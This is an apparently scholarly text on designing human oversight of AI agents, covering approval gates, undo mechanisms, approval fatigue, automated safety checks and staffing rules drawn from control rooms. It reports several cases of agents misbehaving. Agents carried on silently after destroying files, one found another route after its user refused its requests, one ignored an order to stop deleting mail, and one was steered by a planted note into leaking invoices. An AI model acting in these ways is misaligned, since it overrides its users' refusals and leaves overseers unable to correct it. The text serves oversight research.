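Real overseers reject some good actions and miss some bad ones. Let g be the share of good actions that the overseer approves and c the share of bad ones that she catches. Deferring to her is worth

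0.8 × g × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − c) × 20

If she approves 97% of good actions and catches 14% of bad ones, this comes to 7.76 − 3.44 = 4.32. A perfect overseer would add 4 points to the value of acting at once, and she adds 0.32. If she catches only 5%, the result is 7.76 − 3.80 = 3.96, which is slightly worse than having no overseer. She breaks even at 6%. (How many bad actions people catch in practice is a matter for experiments on approval.)

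A stop control is thus of little use without a capable overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. In their model, a robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer to someone who may choose wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reworks the model, likewise describes a robot as less inclined to defer if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational. Designers could make robots less certain, but a robot too unsure of what people want is not very useful.

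The figure of 3.96 does not justify letting an agent bypass a weak overseer. The calculation assumes that everyone knows the odds, but people need to be able to stop an agent partly because its estimates are sometimes wrong. It is better to make the overseer more capable, since in this example every extra 10% of bad actions she catches is worth another 0.4.

One way to do that is to tell her what the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does. In their example, someone wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows which of two versions of an operating system her computer runs, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. The combinations have these values:

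| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks before running the code but cannot tell her which kind it has, her best policy is to agree only when she has the new version, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even when the AI wants exactly what the human wants and the human reasons perfectly, they may do best if the AI sometimes acts without asking. But if the AI could tell her which code it has, she could decide correctly every time, and the average would rise to 2.

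Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows, and has no need to defer to someone who knows nothing that it doesn't. However, giving the human somewhat more information sometimes leads the AI to defer less. These results assume that asking takes no time or effort and that the human never errs, which is far from the recruitment officer's situation. They still give the designer another reason to show her the whole application, since her consent adds little if the agent already knows everything she knows.

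### Ways of undoing an agent's work

Overseers will miss some bad actions, so they also need ways to undo them. One is the *snapshot*, a saved copy of an earlier state that people can restore. It has to be stored where the agent can't access it. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that records successive versions of a project, but Git normally keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, and it doesn't track files outside the project.

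With *staged changes*, the agent works on a draft, which takes effect only when a person commits it. With *delayed commitment*, an action takes effect after a waiting period unless someone stops it, as with the 24-hour hold on rejection emails. If the overseer is too busy to answer, a staged change doesn't happen, but a delayed one does. On the Metropolitan Railway, a driver who heard a warning charge and then saw no further signal had to assume danger. An AI agent that deletes records should probably also treat silence as a reason to stop, though for routine work this may lose too much time.

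*Compensating actions* leave the original action in place and use a new one to offset effects it has already had outside the system. For example, the shop charges a customer whose bill was too low, or the chain invites an applicant it had rejected. Compensating actions are often imperfect. Perez notes that if an agent sells someone's investments by mistake, unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

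### Damage to files

The best evidence on how often people can recover from an AI system's mistakes comes from agents that write software on a user's own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the pages where programmers report faults. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

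Of the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Some had very small causes. For example, one agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" also stands for that folder. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

Of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss, which was total in 23% and partial in 17%. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed the problem at once, but about one in ten found out only later, when an undo may no longer work.

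These percentages describe reported cases, and people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute, so a deployer cannot use them to estimate how often its agent will destroy something. They still show that recovery often fails when nobody has prepared for it.

Zhong and colleagues then built a file system, YoloFS, that makes such preparation automatic. It stages every change an agent makes to files, so the originals stay intact until the user commits the changes. The agent cannot commit them. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a "formatter" that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in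 8. It accepted the changes in the other 3, in one case because it mistook the deletion of the source code for a normal part of publishing a program. The originals survived in those 3 tasks because nobody had committed the changes.

The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made the damage easy to spot. In the 3 cases that the agent missed, the user has to catch the damage herself. She can still refuse the changes, but the experiment did not test whether real users would notice, in a long list of edits, one that deleted the source code.

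### Effects that nobody can take back

YoloFS lets a user restore a file that an agent deleted, but it cannot undo the leak of a password that an agent has read, so it asks her before an agent opens files that may hold secrets. It covers only files, so its snapshots cannot reverse an email or a payment that the agent has sent.

| What the agent did | How people can repair it | What they cannot restore |
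|---|---|---|
| Deleted or overwrote a file | Restore a snapshot | Work done since the snapshot |
| Changed a customer's record | Correct the entry | Decisions that others based on the wrong entry |
| Sent a payment to the wrong person | Ask for it back, or sue | Money that the recipient has spent or hidden |
| Rejected a good applicant | Apologise and reopen the application | The job, if somebody else has taken it |
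| Leaked a password | Replace it | Whatever a thief copied in the meantime |
| Disclosed a medical condition | Ask recipients to delete the message | The secret |

A deployer should use the last column to decide where to put its overseers. In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and does harm of 20 otherwise. If a good undo function cuts that harm to 5, acting at once is worth 8 − 1 = 7. Deferring to the overseer who approves 97% of good actions and catches 14% of bad ones is worth less, at 7.76 − 0.86 = 6.90. Asking her first is better only if she catches more than 24% of bad actions, compared with 6% without the undo function. For changes that are easy to reverse, she may do more good by looking for mistakes afterwards, if she finds them while the undo still works.

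She cannot undo a disclosure or a payment afterwards. If the agent is about to send a customer's medical details to a stranger, she has to see the message before it goes.

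## Approval gates and what people do at them

An approval gate is a point where an AI system must wait for a person's consent before it acts. It is the obvious safeguard for irreversible payments and disclosures, and companies that sell AI agents rely on it heavily. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found gates in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. A gate gives the overseer causal power, since the system cannot act until she agrees, but it protects people only if she refuses harmful requests.

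### From request to refusal

The designer first decides which actions trigger the gate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a manual mode in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read files in the folder where it starts but must ask before it edits a file, runs a command or reads files elsewhere. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it once, tell Claude Code to stop asking about such commands, or refuse.

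A refusal rarely ends the task, because developers build agents to look for another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee had turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then noticed that it had stopped asking and was carrying on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues want gates to distinguish refusing one action ("you may not read my password file") from refusing a whole approach ("do nothing that needs my password"). If the recruitment officer refuses a rejection email and the agent treats the refusal as covering only that email, it may send the applicant a reworded one.

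Some gates cover a whole plan. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows the scientist a card listing the goal, the method, the samples the agent may use and the number of injections it may make. If she approves, the agent works through the plan without asking again, while software checks each step against the limits she approved. If she refuses, nothing reaches the instrument, and the agent can revise the plan and ask again.

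Either kind of gate needs software to enforce it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

### What the person can change

A person "in the loop" may have a lot of influence or almost none. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort set-ups by what the human can change. They use a model from theoretical computer science in which a program can pause and consult an outside source, called an oracle, which here is a person. A consultation is a *real query* only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine does not count as an output.

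- **Trivial monitoring** contains no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action** contains exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- **Involved interaction** contains more than one, with no limit fixed in advance.

Their example is a route planner. A driver can accept or ignore the one route it offers, choose among several routes, or work out the trip with it in a conversation that may end with a suggestion to take the train. Similarly, the recruitment officer is only monitoring if all she can do is release or block a finished rejection. She is involved if she can tell the agent to disregard gaps in employment, then review the new ranking and correct it again. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because the person can catch a problem early and contribute her own judgement, although it is then harder to work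 out afterwards who caused an error.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of a person's influence. A coding agent that changes course after every refusal fits the formal definition of involved interaction, even if its user approves everything without reading it. Chiodo and colleagues warn that many small interactions may barely alter the result. They also cite a 2023 case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision as solely automated, despite a human at the end of the process, because a lender had relied heavily on an agency's credit score.

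### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to approval gates. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

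The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it let through. By subtraction, 110 commands got past both. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, so the testers would probably have added little as a second check.

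The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the group that reached 50. Even so, 5% is too low to make an overseer worth asking in the off-switch example, where one action in five was harmful and the overseer had to catch more than 6% of the bad ones.

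The design limits what these numbers can show. The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had no stake in the outcome and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. Each met only one planted command, and users who meet real dangers might learn to look harder. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product and wants users to leave agents running longer. The rate for people protecting their own work could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the automated check.

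Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have had riskier projects.

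Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harm. It does show that the same people will read and object when they have something to judge.

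Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though testers in an experiment missed six dangerous commands out of seven. The advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and the user expects them, has time for them and knows what is at stake. The testers were not working under those conditions.

### Fatigue and what it leaves unexplained

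*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny that follows when someone has to give consent again and again. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models it with a simple formula for a reviewer's reliability:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that she stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of actions she has already reviewed, and C is the number she can review before she tires. If C is 25, she stops every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, 60% of them after 45 reviews, and 20% from 65 reviews onwards.

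Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them hard to judge. When the system sent all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the riskiest 64% and let the rest run, 42% got through, because she was less tired when she reviewed them. An attacker can also exploit her fatigue by hiding one malicious request behind 50 harmless ones, which worked 40% of the time against a system that sent most of the routine actions to her.

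Turan assumed the shape of this curve and did not measure it in people. Anthropic's data support the decline but not the starting point, since fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. A deployer may therefore gain little by only cutting the number of prompts, and must also change what the person sees and how she reads it.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Otherwise, a program could make it a rule to allow deletions just because a tired user kept approving them.

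### Better gates

One remedy is to sort actions by how much harm they can do and whether they can be undone. Auto mode lets Claude Code read and search files without any check. It also allows edits inside the project, because programmers can usually reverse those edits with Git. Commands and actions that reach outside the project go to the automated check. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents already looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers suggest that a prompt should state whether and how an action can be undone, and require a second confirmation if it can't.

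Sorting actions by risk requires agreement about what is risky, which may be hard to reach. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a deployer should settle such differences before the agent starts work.

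Users could also set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action and blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an automated check passed to them, and blocked 54%. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked only 40%.

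The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so a deployer cannot judge a gate by asking overseers whether they feel in charge. However, some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome.

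A user who is asked to approve a plan still remembers what she wanted and can change the direction of the work. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents instead run from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early error can spoil everything after it. However, the agent may not follow the approved plan unless software enforces it, as in the laboratory.

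A *sandbox* removes the need for many prompts. It is a closed-off space in which the agent can act freely but cannot reach other files or the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxes also protect only what lies outside them. In July 2025, the coding agent Replit Agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent access to live systems during development work.

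The remaining remedy is to show people what an action will bring about. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads it to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

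The researchers gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided them among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
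| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Arranging it around the consequence seemed to help further, but the benefit is uncertain with 20 people per version. Hossain and colleagues estimate 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). Where the harm depended on several linked steps, both versions did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. Half the requests were harmful, so participants also knew what to look for more often than real overseers do. People's attention drifts when harmful requests are rare.

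Better prompts also take longer to read. Volunteers took about twice as long with the consequence prompt as with the short description, so the same staff can handle only about half as many requests. The designer can supply the evidence, but the deployer has to give staff enough time to review it or reduce the number of requests.

### When software does the checking

Anthropic has largely stopped asking Claude Code users to approve each action. It made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

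In auto mode, a second AI model receives the user's messages and the action that Claude Code proposes. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders the actions it flags. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. In Anthropic's tests before the August study, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Researchers are testing variants, and the automated approvers in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also roll back the commands they block.

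A deployer that replaces a weak human check with a stronger automated one may have fulfilled its secondary duty, or it may have ended the primary duty that the secondary duty was meant to support.

One argument that it has fulfilled the duty is that it makes little difference to an applicant whether a person or a program catches an unfair rejection. If a program catches 89 unfair rejections in 100 and a tired reviewer catches 14, insisting on the reviewer would harm applicants for the sake of appearances. With no human input, Hossain and colleagues' automated gate cut harmful actions in 120 runs from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, while each agent completed its legitimate task in only four fewer runs. Automation can also help the overseer directly. If software handles the routine requests, she has more attention for the rest, which is what a secondary duty requires that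 she be given.

An opponent can reply that this confuses two duties. The deployer may have met its duty to reduce risk, but if no person has the task of noticing and correcting harmful actions, there is no primary duty for the deployer to support. Something may also be lost when no person has that task, because a person at a gate gives permission as well as spotting errors. Wang and colleagues argue that only the user knows what she wants, that her instructions are often too vague to make it clear, and that no model can supply information she never gave. Anthropic's tests support this, because in most of the misses its researchers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Wang and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate a model that guards an agent much as they manipulate the agent itself.

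Their further argument from industry practice is now out of date. In April 2026, they wrote that no product relied on a model alone to judge safety, but four months later Anthropic made a model the default judge of individual actions. Handing doubtful cases back to people does not always help either. In Yan's second group, the automated check referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

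The argument that only a human can give consent also depends on whose interests are at stake. A programmer's consent largely settles whether an agent may delete her own files, but a recruitment officer's consent does not make it fair for an agent to reject an applicant. The officer is there to protect the applicant, so the argument is a much weaker reason to keep her at the gate. A better reason is that automated checks repeat their mistakes. If a thousand employers use the same check and it misjudges career breaks, it will do so at all of them, and the error could last for years if nobody is looking. Reviewers who stop reviewing may also lose the skill to take over.

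Replacing the human check with an automated one can therefore fulfil the duty to the people at risk, if it reduces the risk enough. It fulfils the secondary duty only if an overseer still has a task and the means to do it. Her primary duty then changes from checking every action to supervising the automated check. She reviews a sample of the actions it allowed, decides the cases it could not settle, and stops the agent when the check fails. To do this, she needs a record of the check's decisions and the power to change its rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often offer neither, and make users choose between constant prompts and automated reviewers they can barely see into or control. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents wanted lasting logs.

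A deployer that removes the overseer altogether ends the primary duty. This is not always wrong, since some machines run safely within fixed limits. But the deployer must then show that the automated check is enough by itself, and it cannot call the result human oversight. The AI Act will rule this out for high-risk systems once its duties apply. Keeping someone at a gate where she can catch almost nothing may be worse than removing her openly, because she can end up with the blame. Chiodo and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It warned its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, yet only the operator faced criminal liability.

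The retail chain could give its officer a task she can do. Suppose an automated check reviews all 1,200 applications and passes 36 doubtful rejections to her each day. If she can spend 60% of an eight-hour day reviewing, at six minutes per case, she has time for 48 cases. She can decide the 36 and also examine 12 randomly chosen rejections that the check approved, or 60 in a five-day week. If 2% of the approved rejections are unfair, she will find about one a week. This is too few to protect each applicant, but over a month or two it could expose a fault that affects hundreds of them, if the chain does not fill those hours with other work.

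## Staffing, workload and fatigue rules from control rooms

The recruitment officer can supervise an automated check only if she is alert, at her desk and free of other work. Control room operators at nuclear plants, pipelines and refineries are in much the same position. A few of them monitor largely automated machinery, and they may have only minutes to act when something goes wrong. Regulators and industry bodies in these sectors have set figures for working hours, crew sizes and alarms to keep enough alert people on duty.

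### Hours and crews at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the hours of reactor operators, security guards and others whose work directly affects safety. *Work hours*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets these limits for each person:

- at most 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days
- a break of at least 10 hours between shifts, or 8 when a crew is changing its schedule
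- a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days
- either a minimum number of days off or an average of no more than 54 hours a week, taken over up to six weeks.

Breaks during a shift count as work unless the plant gives people a real chance to sleep and somewhere to do it.

The figures are partly a matter of judgement. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours* records a 1982 policy with nearly the same limits, except that it allowed 24 hours of work in any 48-hour period, and the limit is now 26. Few people are at their best in the sixteenth hour of a shift, so the limits only rule out the worst schedules. They also cover fewer people than campaigners wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* reports that industry representatives argued that a tired engineer's miscalculation matters less when a second engineer must check it and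 a third person must approve it. By that reasoning, hours limits matter most for an overseer whose mistakes nobody else will catch.

A separate rule sets the minimum number of licensed operators. The NRC introduced it in 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a site with one running reactor to have two senior operators and two operators on every shift. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

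Together, the two rules determine how many people a plant must employ. Filling four positions around the clock takes 4 × 168 = 672 hours of work a week. At an average of 54 hours each, that requires 12.4 people, so the plant needs at least 13 licensed operators. It needs more in practice, because people take holidays and their training counts towards their hours.

Except in a declared emergency, a plant may exceed the limits on working hours only through a documented waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers and exceptions* requires a senior manager to decide that the extra work is necessary for safety or security. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker's fatigue, normally face to face and no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The plant must record its reasons and review its waivers once a year to judge whether it has enough staff. In June 2026, the NRC's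 *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed ending plants' annual fatigue reports to the regulator and adding an exception, with substitute limits, for events in which staff must stay on site. Ending the reports would reduce paperwork, but it would probably make it harder for the NRC to notice a plant that relies on overtime.

### Sleep and alarms

The US rule for pipeline control rooms (Federal Register, *Pipeline Safety*, 2009) leaves more to the company. Its fatigue provisions are the same for gas pipelines (section 192.631) and hazardous liquid pipelines (Code of Federal Regulations, *Control room management*). Companies must arrange shifts so that controllers can get eight hours of continuous sleep, train controllers and their supervisors to recognise fatigue, and set a maximum number of working hours, which the rule does not specify.

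The regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), recommends limits on working hours in its non-binding *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018). For controllers who work outside ordinary daytime schedules, PHMSA suggests at most 14 duty hours in any 24 and 65 in any seven days, including meetings and training, followed by at least 35 hours off. A company that departs from these figures must be able to show that it has not increased the risk of fatigue. PHMSA also holds that the rule applies even if the software can detect a fault and make the pipeline safe by itself. A deployer of AI might argue instead that good automation makes the overseer's fatigue unimportant.

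A rested controller can still have too much to do. The liquid-pipeline rule requires companies to check at least once a year, at intervals of no more than 15 months, that the volume of activity leaves each controller enough time to analyse and react to alarms. The best-known figures for a manageable load are in a voluntary guide by EEMUA, a British-based engineering association. The guide is now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives the benchmarks as an average of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and a peak of ten in ten minutes. It contrasts them with averages of 900 to 2,000 a day in various industries and a peak of 350 in ten minutes in power generation. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the chemical engineers' professional body IChemE, describes an "alarm flood" as a rate beyond what the operator can manage,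 such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

Some control rooms meet the benchmark. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, about a quarter averaged one or two, and the rest, roughly four in ten, averaged more. Companies can reduce alarms by redesigning the system, so they do not always have to hire more people to make the workload manageable.

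### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed while operators were restarting it after maintenance. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its final investigation report (2007) that operators had pumped flammable liquid into the tower for about three hours without draining any. The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. He was running three processing units alone, because BP had reduced the number of board operators from two to one. The night-shift lead operator had worked 33 days in a row, and the day-shift lead operator 37.

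His schedule shows why a daily limit is not enough:

| | US nuclear limit | US pipeline guidance | Texas City board operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in 24 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Hours in seven days | 72 | 65 | 84 |
| Long break | 34 hours in any nine days | 35 hours after 65 duty hours | None in 29 days |

Nuclear plants also face pressure during maintenance shutdowns, when they may relax the normal rules on days off. But the 72-hour limit and the 34-hour break still apply, so a nuclear plant could not have used this schedule without a waiver. US refineries had no comparable limits, and BP had no fatigue policy.

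Rested operators might also have overfilled the tower, because its level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Fatigue probably made the operators less likely to question the gauge. Sterz and colleagues include epistemic access and self-control among their conditions for effective oversight. The board operator lacked both, and better rest would have restored only self-control.

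### Überlingen

Shortly before midnight on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, many of them children. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling the airspace from Zurich. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its findings in 2004.

One of Skyguide's two controllers on duty had gone to rest. The other was working at two stations, on different radio frequencies, and was occupied with a delayed flight landing at Friedrichshafen. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict warning on his radar screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but could not get through. He noticed the two planes less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Their onboard collision-avoidance system instructed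 them to climb, but they followed him. The cargo crew also descended, as their own system had instructed.

The Bureau listed the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's descent among the immediate causes. One underlying cause it found was that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Requiring a minimum number of controllers on the roster would not have prevented this, because two were already rostered. The US nuclear rule is better designed in this respect because it specifies who must be in the room and at the controls.

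In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The controller never stood trial because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004. The convictions fit Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account, in which people who fail to provide safe conditions can be to blame for what then goes wrong. But the court did not have to decide how much blame the controller deserved.

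### Testing a crew against its worst case

Minimum crew sizes and limits on hours do not show whether a particular crew could have coped on a given night. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned a method for assessing whether crews can cope after it saw chemical companies cutting their operating teams. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes the method. According to *HSE CRR 348/2001*, a summary by the industry group FABIG, the method flags when a process has too few staff but is not designed to calculate a minimum.

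The assessors choose several accident scenarios, including the worst credible one, and work through them with the people who run the plant. They then answer yes-or-no questions about whether the crew could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant back to safety in time. For example, they ask whether someone is always watching the process, whether a colleague could arrive soon enough if an operator needed help, and whether the crew could still communicate if the normal equipment failed. Each "no" marks a weakness that the company must remove. The method also rates matters such as fatigue, training and the management of change on "ladders", whose rungs describe practice from poor to good. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extended the method to automated plant.

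The retail chain could apply the same test to its recruitment officer. In the arrangement described earlier, she examines 12 rejections a day, chosen at random from those that an automated check approved. Suppose a software update makes the agent unfairly reject people with career breaks, and the automated check misses the fault, so that one in ten of the rejections it approves is unfair. Even if the officer recognises every unfair rejection she sees, there is a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that she will see none on the first day. The first unfair rejection emails would then go out when their 24-hour hold ends.

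So the crew fails at detection. A second officer who checked another 12 random cases would reduce the chance of missing the fault to 8%. An automatic alarm for any sudden change in the rejection rate might do better and cost less. The test should also cover the officer's lunch hour, her holidays and a day when the designer's helpline is down, because the Überlingen collision happened when several such absences coincided.

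### How many vehicles one person can support

Driverless taxi companies have released some of the few public figures on how many automated systems one person supports. Cruise, a US company that has since closed its taxi business, told CNBC in November 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive said the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. In February 2026 its competitor Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some of those cars are parked or charging, so each assistant supports fewer than 43 cars on the road.

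By a rough calculation from Cruise's figures, 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time take up 60% of one assistant's time, which leaves her a reasonable margin. But if the cars need help independently of one another, two or more will need it at the same moment about 12% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. Pooling ten assistants across 200 cars keeps the ratio the same, but requests then outnumber assistants only about 4% of the time.

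Pooling helps little when requests have a common cause. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what they should do. Replies took longer than usual, and stationary cars blocked streets. The same could happen to a deployer whose agents all depend on one database. Such a deployer should set its staffing ratio for the worst credible hour and decide in advance what agents will do if nobody answers.

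These ratios are also a poor guide for the recruitment officer, because a remote assistant mostly responds to requests for help from cars. The officer has to find unfair rejections that both the agent and the automated check missed, which takes time even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Rules for overseers of AI

Software could enforce a maximum number of agents or cases per overseer by adapting the reactor rule, under which a reactor may not run without a licensed person at the controls. The software would count the qualified overseers who are logged in and available, and allow only as many actions as they can supervise under the load formula given earlier. If the recruitment officer went to lunch without a replacement, the agent could continue to score applications but not send rejections. Skyguide's managers let unstaffed hours become normal, and this limit would prevent the recruitment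 officer's manager from doing the same.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one overseer on duty around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. That is expensive, and most retail chains would do better to stop the agent's rejections at night. Where an agent must keep running, the relief overseer has to be as well qualified as the person she replaces, and the two need a proper handover. PHMSA requires a handover even after an uneventful shift, because the next controller needs to know that nothing happened. For an AI agent, the handover should include paused tasks, pending actions and anything odd that the last overseer was still looking into.

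Limits on daily hours do not restrict how long someone reviews without a break. Britain's scheme for air traffic controllers' hours has required breaks totalling half an hour for every two hours of operational duty. A deployer could start with that figure, but people who approve an AI system's actions may tire sooner. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. The testers were reading short commands, so 50 is not a general limit. The recruitment officer's cases take six minutes each, and her limit might be much lower.

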